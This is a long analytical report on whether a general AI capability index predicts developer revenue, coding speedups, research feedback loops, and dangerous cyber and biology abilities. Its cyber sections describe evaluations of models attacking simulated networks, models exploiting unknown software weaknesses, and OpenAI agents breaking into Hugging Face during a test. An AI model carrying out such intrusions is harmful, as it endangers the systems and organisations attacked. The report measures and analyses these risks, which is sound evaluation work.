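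The figures for summer 2026 are less certain. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says Anthropic reported $65 billion for the end of July, but Reuters attributed the figure to one unnamed source. Unnamed sources also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had passed $40 billion by August, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026).

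The next table compares these figures with the fit. It applies the formula first to the index frontier and then to each company's best model, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026.

| Period | Company | Actual growth | Predicted from the frontier | Predicted from its own best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | OpenAI | 3.6x | 6.7x | 6.7x |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Anthropic | 9x | 6.7x | 11x |
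| December 2025 to summer 2026 | OpenAI | 1.9x | 3.1x | 2.8x |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | Anthropic | 7.2x | 3.1x | 6.8x |

The frontier rose by 12.4 points in the first period and 7.4 in the second. Based on these gains, the fit predicts too much growth for OpenAI in both periods and less than half of Anthropic's actual growth in 2026. It predicts Anthropic's growth much better when based on the gains of Anthropic's own models. Those models gained more points than the frontier because they began 2025 more than eight points behind it and were in the lead by June 2026. The fit still overestimates OpenAI's growth when based on OpenAI's own models.

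However, the formula describes whichever developer earns the most, which was OpenAI at the end of 2025 and Anthropic by July 2026. The leader's revenue grew from $6 billion to $65 billion while the frontier rose by 20 points. That is a tenfold increase for every 19 points, which would mean about 13% more revenue per point. The AI Futures Project's forecast uses a similar figure. It estimates that revenue is currently growing five- to sevenfold a year, though it expects growth to slow soon. With the index rising 15 points a year, the current rate means a tenfold increase for every 18 to 21 points.

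Errors in the data could explain some of the mismatch. The scores of the two models that mark the frontier in 2025 each have a margin of error of a point or two. If those errors are independent, the predicted growth for that year could range from about 4.6x to 10x, which includes Anthropic's growth but not OpenAI's.

Accounting can matter as much as measurement error. In September, news reports put OpenAI's run rate at about $70 billion, but the Financial Times then found a figure close to $50 billion in investor documents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). One explanation is that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships, to match Anthropic's accounting. Another, from Business Today, is that investors had applied 70% growth to a base of $40 billion. Under the revenue formula, the gap between $50 billion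 and $70 billion equals 2.2 points on the index, or about two months of progress.

### Capability or the calendar?

Two quantities that both grow steadily will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue has grown tenfold each year. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so these two trends alone would produce the formula. To find out whether revenue follows capability or just grows with time, we need a period in which the index's growth rate changed.

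The frontier rose by 4 points between the middle of 2023 and the middle of 2024, and by 17.5 over the following year. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites the company's stock-market filing, which lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue grew 9-fold and then 12-fold, whereas the frontier's gains predict 1.8-fold and 15-fold growth. Anthropic's best models gained about 10 and 13 points, which predicts 5-fold and 7-fold growth. A company with $41 million in sales can grow quickly just by finding its first customers, so the first year is weak evidence. Still, revenue growth barely changed when the frontier began to rise more than four times as fast.

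Anthropic's quarterly revenue also fits the index poorly. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). It grew 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, although the top Claude score in Epoch AI's table had risen only one point by the middle of the second quarter. Claude Fable 5 had raised that score another 6.5 points by the middle of the third quarter, but revenue grew only 1.45-fold from the second quarter to the third.

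A delay could explain this, since businesses need time to test a model and build it into their work. But a delay of unknown length makes the formula harder to disprove, because almost any surge in revenue follows some model release. The formula may describe growth over a year or two reasonably well, but developers can't use it to predict what their next model will earn in its first quarter if it scores five points higher.

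Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed since the summer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a run-rate figure from a company filing that is 25% higher than July's. If that pace continued for a year, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold, far below the tenfold growth of earlier years. Anthropic warns investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", Kahawatungu reports.

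### What else moved revenue

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each unit of text the models process. Revenue can therefore rise because existing customers use the models more, new customers arrive or prices change. The filing suggests heavier use mattered most. Kahawatungu cites a net revenue retention of about 900%, which normally means customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, so new customers probably contributed the smaller part. Existing customers have reason to use the models for more work when the models improve, but also when the products built on them improve or when customers get more practice using them.

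OpenAI's growth had other sources. It sold more subscriptions, started an advertising business and cut the prices of some models to compete with cheaper rivals, according to Financial Express. A price cut can lower revenue even when customers get more from the models. As one reader of the AI Futures Project's update pointed out, competition can also keep revenue down as capability rises.

Another reader argued that generous financing could keep revenue climbing while capability stood still. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with each of them, according to CNA. These deals inflate the cloud companies' sales more directly than Anthropic's, but they also let Anthropic sell more than it could otherwise afford to supply. In 2025, Anthropic's operating costs were about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue.

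The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula leaves out profit margins and the share of computing capacity that developers use to serve customers. It adds that revenue might not grow exponentially with the ECI even if both stayed constant.

To isolate the value of capability, researchers would need to know how much more customers will pay for the better of two models sold in the same product. Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough technical substitute, using older estimates of how far a better model can replace additional computing. These imply that one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more computing when a model does research work. For such work, a buyer would have little reason to pay a premium above that range, because running more copies of the older model would be cheaper. The range is very uncertain, however, because the estimates combine two studies with different tasks and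 generations of models.

Revenue also measures what developers collect, which may differ greatly from what users gain, so a tenfold rise in sales is poor evidence of a tenfold rise in economic benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite choice experiments in which people valued AI chatbots at substantially more than the developers' revenues. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years.

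### Why the coding formula subtracts one

Coding uplift is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, so an uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one, which measures only what AI adds. When uplift rises from 1.1x to 1.2x, programmers work 9% faster than before, but AI's contribution doubles.

The bottleneck formula shows why uplift minus one might grow exponentially. If a share s of the work is automated, the formula gives an uplift of 1/(1 − s), so uplift minus one is s/(1 − s), the odds that a given piece of work is automated. The AI Futures Project assumes that s follows a logistic curve as capability rises. If that curve levels off at 100%, equal steps in capability multiply these odds by a constant factor, so uplift minus one grows exponentially with the index.

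The group's full model combines human and AI labour in a more complicated way, and its curve would level off above 100% if it continued. A limit of exactly 100% would mean that people are always better at some important coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. The higher limit makes uplift grow faster than exponentially as automation nears completion. The table uses the simple bottleneck formula, starts at about 2x and doubles the odds every five months. The 105% limit is an invented example.

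| Months from now | Share automated (limit 100%) | Uplift | Share automated (limit 105%) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2x | 53% | 2.1x |
| 5 | 67% | 3x | 70% | 3.3x |
| 10 | 80% | 5x | 84% | 6.3x |
| 15 | 89% | 9x | 93% | 15x |
| 20 | 94% | 17x | 99% | 85x |

Uplift reaches 20x after 21 months on the first curve and 16 months on the second. The curves would be almost impossible to tell apart today because they differ by only a few percent at the start.

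At the current pace of 15 ECI points a year, the index rises about six points in five months. A five-point gain would then raise uplift from 2x to 2.7x, or from 10x to nearly 17x. On a job that takes 100 hours without AI, however, the first increase would save another 13 hours and the second only 4.

### Conflicting estimates of coding speed

For the forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, uses a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. He treats the estimates of 1.04x to 1.2x from METR's developer trial as roughly a lower bound because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 4x, in an internal survey in April 2026. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 20x from each starting point.

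| Uplift today | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2x | 33 | 23 |
| 2x | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | 13 | 9 |

At the slower rate, the date varies by more than two and a half years depending on which estimate of current uplift is used. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

The shorter doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys. In the first, which covered 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the median estimate of uplift from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.25x. The 4x figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in that time, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. But Mythos Preview scored above the long-term trend of Anthropic's models on the index, so the AI Futures Project used the later date at which the trend would have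 reached that score. The rise then takes about a year, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

The correction is reasonable if uplift depends on general capability. If better coding tools or more practice caused part of the increase, adjusting for the model's position on the index doesn't remove their effect.

The group recognizes that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this affects the doubling time only if the bias is growing. That is true if employees exaggerate AI's contribution (uplift minus one) by a constant factor. If they instead exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor of 1.2, the true uplifts would be about 1.04x and 3.3x, and AI's contribution would have doubled almost six times. Subtracting one makes the trend very sensitive to small errors when uplift is close to 1x.

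20x may also be the wrong kind of target. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that even a huge speedup for programmers doesn't show that AI can work without them. In the simple bottleneck formula, people still do 5% of the work at 20x. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding gradually, so the speedup shows how close it is to doing all of it. This is plausible if the last 5% resembles the rest, but not if it consists of deciding what to build.

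Kokotajlo takes some confidence from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons all giving similar dates for the Automated Coder. This is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but accept that their existing views may have influenced their choices.

### Can faster coding make the index rise faster?

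If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a gain on the index could help to cause the next one. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research effort added per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

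They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The third quantity is 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become e times as efficient. The product exceeds 1 only if each ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort. For example, a model one point better would have to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

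For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues assume that Anthropic's engineers gained no speed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked four times as fast by the time of the 2026 survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this implies a speed increase of about 9% per point. At that rate, an extra point would eventually lead to about 0.6 of another point, which would lead to about 0.3 more, and so on. The added gains would shrink until they faded out, but the total would be more than twice the original gain.

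They think 4x is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up the whole research process. One estimate they cite suggests that staff account for a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applies to research costs, 9% faster work adds only about 3% to total research effort.

But the conclusion that feedback is currently too weak depends on uncertain inputs, and other values could reverse it. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would lower the formula's threshold from 15% to about 7%. The effect per point has probably also grown. Uplift rose by about 11% per ECI point between the two Anthropic surveys, if Opus 4.8 again stands in for Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that feedback will become strong enough soon.

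Revenue creates a second feedback loop, because a developer can spend it on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but not in their main calculation, partly because it works more slowly. The loop could be strong if the revenue formula holds. Ten times the revenue would buy roughly ten times the training compute, which would add 15 points and bring in ten times the revenue again. The leading developer's actual revenue has grown tenfold for every 19 points, and at that rate each round would add about 80% as many points as the one before. Both calculations assume that capability caused all the growth in revenue, so they probably overstate the effect. Investors have also funded much of the spending so far.

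Anthropic counts a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress as a serious acceleration. On the ECI, the pace would have to rise from about 14 points a year to about 28. If it had doubled in January 2026, the frontier would have reached about 175 by early September, but GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to Epoch AI's existing trend. A doubling that began in July would have put the frontier only about 2.5 points above that trend by then, which is within the margin of error for a single model.

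However, a steady trend doesn't prove that the feedback is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which feedback becomes self-amplifying when it outweighs the growing difficulty of further research. This can happen before any acceleration is visible, and it isn't tied to a particular level of capability. Progress can also be rapid without such feedback, for instance when developers keep buying more computing power.

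Even a real acceleration might have little effect outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms from the broad skills that produce economic value. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. Some of these gains are limited, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. If many of the benchmarks behind an index measure the same narrow skills, the index could rise faster while each point brought less benefit to the rest of the economy.

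## Do dangerous abilities rise in step with general capability?

Companies pay for AI models that can find and repair software faults, and the same skills can help someone break into a computer network. A rise in general capability therefore tends to bring some dangerous ability with it. Cybersecurity is the easiest area in which to test whether dangerous abilities rise at the same rate as general capability, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network and measure how far it gets.

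### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026, completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

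AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported results for two more models. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. The newer version also completed 3 of 10 attacks on a simulated industrial control system, which no model had managed before.

AISI also sets shorter challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. The table includes the success rates on expert-level challenges, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, beside the ECI scores from September 2026.

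| Model | ECI | Expert-level challenges solved | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (early version) | no score | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | no score | | 6 of 10 |

Progress from Opus 4.6 to the early Mythos Preview looks gradual in the average, which rose from half of the steps to about two thirds, but sudden in completed attacks, which went from none to three. Every completed step raises the average, whereas an attempt that stops at step 31 counts as a failure in the last column. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long chain of steps.

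However, this average combines three complete attacks with seven attempts that stopped much earlier. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three full attacks. The other seven attempts averaged just under 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6 averaged. In most attempts, Mythos Preview apparently got stuck at about the same stage as its predecessor, and in the rest it got past the obstacle and completed the attack.

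A few hard steps would explain this pattern. If every step carried the same risk of failure and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its attacks, and one that averaged 22 would finish 46%. The observed rates were 0% and 30%. Hard steps would lower completion rates in this way, but with so few attempts the shortfall could also be chance.

The type of harm determines which of the two measures matters. An attacker who wants to shut down the whole network gains little from completing 20 steps, but a thief may find valuable data halfway through.

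### What the comparison leaves uncertain

GPT-5.5, which sometimes finishes the attack, scores 3.7 points higher on the ECI than Opus 4.6, which can't finish it. Both scores are uncertain. If their errors are independent, Epoch AI's 90% intervals imply a gap of about one to seven points.

The small number of attempts is a bigger problem. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and no successes in ten with a rate of up to 31%. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and three of the 20 succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about one time in five. Digital Watch reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 before AISI reported 3 in 10. The broader pattern is more convincing than a comparison of any two models, since every model AISI tested before Mythos Preview failed to finish and the next two leading models both succeeded.

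Success also depends on spending. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the models were still making progress when they reached that limit. A model that fails on this budget might succeed on a larger one. An attack can therefore become feasible because tokens get cheaper, even if no model scores higher on the index.

AISI's networks were also easy targets because the models started with network access, nobody was defending, and alarms had no consequences. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much difference a defender makes. AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended practice networks. When Opus 4.6 defended a simulated military network, the attacker ended up with none of its 15 machines. On a simulated company network, the same defender tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of captured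 machines by 45%.

The effect of a capability gain can thus depend on who else has it. If attackers and defenders both switch to a model that scores five points higher, the harm may barely change. But defenders have to buy the model, install it and fix the flaws it finds, and an attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't done so. AI can break into real systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

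### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

Observers disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was unusual. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called it "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also held that frontier capabilities remained on trend, though it called the latest models' performance on cyber tasks extraordinary. But the AI Futures Project placed Mythos Preview above Anthropic's long-term trend, and AISI found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend for cyber tasks.

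Epoch AI's September table has no general ECI score for Mythos Preview, so the first part of this dispute rests on Anthropic's own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd explains that Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set of internal benchmarks, and that Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in just over two. Marcus relied on a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, but a reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam had converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, so both sides were using the same data.

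Their baselines differed. Anthropic fitted a line through its own leading models, whose scores rose by 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, a lead of about five months. To compare the model with the whole industry, we can assume that a point on Anthropic's version of the scale equals a point on Epoch AI's, and that Opus 4.6 was on Anthropic's line. Two months of normal progress after Opus 4.6 would then have brought Anthropic to about 157, and adding 5.8 points gives Mythos Preview a score of roughly 163.

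Epoch AI's trend for the industry frontier stood at 159.5 in early April, with a 90% range of about 157 to 164 for the next leading model. A model scoring 163 would be about three months ahead of the trend but still within that range. Anthropic had been slightly behind the frontier, so the same model was a larger jump for Anthropic than for the industry.

This conversion is fragile. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* warns that Anthropic may optimize its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, and that Naam seems to have based his conversion on a single Claude model. It also suggests that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, in which case the jump might be temporary. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the company's old trend.

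### A separate index for cyber

The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at hacking with little effect on its score. Epoch AI therefore calculates a Cyber ECI, using the method described in its *Domain-specific ECI*. It adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general set and estimates the difficulty and slope of each benchmark. It then holds these values fixed and recalculates each model's capability from its cyber results alone. A model with a general score of 160 and a Cyber ECI of 165 does as well on cyber tests as we would expect from a model with a general score of 165.

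Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of this index to compare the two models. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. At 14 points a year, seven months is roughly eight points, more than twice Mythos Preview's estimated lead on the general index. The interval is wide enough that the difference could be smaller, but Mythos Preview probably advanced more in cyber than in general capability.

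The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the two models' scores on expert-level challenges were within the margin of error. That comparison used the early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show how far the newer version had pulled ahead.

Epoch AI scales every domain index, including the Cyber ECI, to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. The Cyber ECI therefore can't show whether cyber ability and general capability have grown at the same rate over the years. It can reveal a one-off jump in cyber ability, or a family of models that is unusually strong at cyber tasks.

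Time horizons give a rough answer because they measure ability in task length, not index points. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For METR's software tasks, the figure was 4.2 months. With the general index rising by 14 points a year, task length doubled every 5.5 points in cyber and every 4.9 points in software. So cyber ability seems to have kept roughly in step with general capability until early 2026.

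The models of spring 2026 broke that pattern. AISI had estimated the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. With a doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would have reached about 40 minutes by early April. But AISI has six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI says it can't tell whether this is an isolated break or a faster trend. Six tasks are very few, and experts estimated the length of most tasks in the suite without timing anyone. AISI had also estimated the doubling time at eight months as recently as November.

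### Skills that separate at the same score

Even "cyber ability" combines skills that can improve at different rates. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, which is a way to take advantage of that weakness. Most of the benchmarks in its index measure exploit development, where Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance. The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret.

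Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These are among the few figures that connect a new model to an outcome outside a test. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the increase could come from more searching as well as from a better model.

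The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI systems. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Earlier models had apparently found most of the vulnerabilities already. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which weaknesses are serious. That could still matter a lot, since people have to check each report before they fix anything.

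Skills diverged more sharply in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. It scores 166 on the ECI, five points above the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 55.9% to 88.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Evasion, the ability to avoid detection, barely changed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. An attacker who still gets caught at the same stage may gain little from being better at analysing programs.

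### Novices in a laboratory

Biology differs because a dangerous project there includes physical work that a language model can't do. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted a core sequence of tasks in a real laboratory, some with mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

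These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't show whether AI helped or hindered participants. A rough calculation suggests that AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of completing the sequence by almost 80% to nearly tripling it. To detect a doubling reliably, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

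Results on single tasks are more informative because more people succeed at them. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty interval also allowed for no benefit. If that figure were right and the tasks were independent, success on a sequence of three would become 2.7 times as likely. The trial is therefore compatible with either a worrying effect or none. But it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the people who had them still failed.

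We can infer much less from the trial about the models of 2026. The best score on the ECI was about 147 in June 2025 and 166 in September 2026, and nobody has published a similar trial with the newer models. A better model could help novices considerably if they fail because they lack an explanation or can't tell what went wrong, but it may help very little if they fail because they lack hands-on practice. They may also be unable to use better advice, like the consultants in Merali's trial, whose work was no better when they had a stronger model.

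The trial also leaves out experts, who already have the practical skill. A model could be little help to a beginner and still save a trained team months by suggesting a better approach. So even within biology, the effect of a step on the index depends on who is using the model.

### Levels defined by consequences

In their main safety rules, developers describe what a dangerous model would enable somebody to do and then judge whether a model has reached that level, rather than relying on a general index. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends starting with severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and working back to the attacker and the weaknesses involved. Anthropic's standard for AI research is also based on an effect, a doubling of the pace of progress.

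OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level removes an obstacle that currently stops attackers from operating on a larger scale. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

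OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the decision as a precaution. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same rating in July. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement, it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Goryachev quotes a September statement in which OpenAI confirmed that Astra "meets the Critical threshold". The experts had found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use unknown weaknesses to break into well-protected browsers and operating systems.

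Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons that could do far more damage. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help but had not reached CB-2.

These levels help a government decide what to protect, which a score of 166 does not. The definition of Critical, for example, specifies the targets and the amount of human help involved. Levels can also account for different routes to the same harm. A specialised model might be dangerous in one field despite a modest general score, and a rule based on the index would not cover it.

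The drawback of defining a threshold in words is that someone has to interpret them, deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be. Irregular found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI nevertheless rated it Critical. The finding and the rating can both be right, because developing an exploit for a well-protected program is different from completing an attack on a fully protected organisation. But another developer with the same evidence might have rated it High. The company that makes the judgement also faces stricter controls and delayed sales if it chooses the higher rating.

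Levels also give little warning before they change. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 156 on the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol 161 and Astra 166. The rating stayed at High for the first five-point rise, then moved to Critical with the next. Only four weeks passed between the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and the announcement that Astra might be Critical. Anyone following only the ratings would have seen no change for six months and then a jump, although scores on tests of separate skills were rising throughout. Publishing those scores between changes in level would give defenders more time, even if nobody knew exactly where the next level began.

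### From a test score to expected harm

A more ambitious approach estimates harm directly, as a number that can rise with every improvement in AI models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) attempts this with nine risk models, each of which covers a particular kind of attacker and target and divides the attack into steps. Security experts, and language models playing that role, estimate how AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combines these estimates and their uncertainty.

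In its simplest form, the calculation is a product:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The harm from attacks depends heavily on factors other than the model's ability, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 groups each try 10 attacks a year, and 2% succeed. A better model then doubles both the number of attacks each group can try and the chance that each succeeds. Successful attacks would rise from 20 to 80 a year. If each caused $1 million of damage, annual harm would rise from $20 million to $80 million.

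| Situation | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| Better model, same groups | 100 | 20 | 4% | 80 |
| Better model, open to beginners | 300 | 20 | 4% | 240 |
| Open to beginners, stronger defences | 300 | 20 | 1% | 60 |

The model improves by the same amount in each of the last three rows, yet harm grows to between 3 and 12 times its original level. Limiting access could reduce the harm further. If only 10 of the original 100 groups obtained the better model, there would be 26 successful attacks a year, just 30% more than before. A developer that restricts a dangerous model to trusted testers relies on this effect, and loses it if someone steals the model or releases an equally capable one.

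Such a calculation makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two people who expect very different amounts of harm from Astra may agree about its skills but disagree about how quickly companies fix their software. The calculation can also show which test would be most useful. Another exploit benchmark adds little if the result depends mainly on whether attackers avoid detection.

The weak point is the link from a score to the chance of success, where Barrett and colleagues have to rely on judgement because few real attacks come with a record of which model the attacker used and how often it failed. Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be off by a factor of about four when the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 when they all point the same way. The larger error is plausible because experts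 who overestimate AI are likely to overestimate several factors at once.

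## Can a test be scored in units of real work or money?

Benchmark scores are hard to translate into revenue or damage, partly because most benchmarks consist of exercises that nobody needs done. Several groups have therefore built tests from professional work. Scores on these tests measure the share of jobs completed or fees earned, so a gain of five percentage points has some meaning outside the test.

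### Three tests made of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. It covers 44 computer-based occupations with large wage bills, chosen from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of American GDP. Workers in these occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human's, without being told which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

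*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. They include animations advertising earbuds and a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The projects took 29 hours and cost about $600 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

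The third test comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. For *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 client projects for five to ten days each. Each project produced a simulated workplace with an average of 166 files, including emails, contracts and spreadsheets. The experts then wrote 480 tasks of about two hours each. In one, the AI has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a folder that also holds papers about another client. A language model checks each answer, which must meet every criterion on a list of up to ten.

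Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the three tests for Epoch AI in February 2026.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, design, 3D models | Short written answers |
| What counts as success | Experts prefer it or call it a tie | A client would accept it | It meets every criterion |
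| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the other two tests. Both models score 155 on the ECI. So at the same ECI score, AI could do most of the work, almost none of it, or about a third, depending on the test.

### Why the scores ranged from 4% to 74%

Task length doesn't explain these results well. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but came second. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the Remote Labor Index, reports in its update *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* that success on the index doesn't fall as projects take people longer. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finish some long ones in minutes. In the MIT ratings of office tasks, length was also only weakly related to success.

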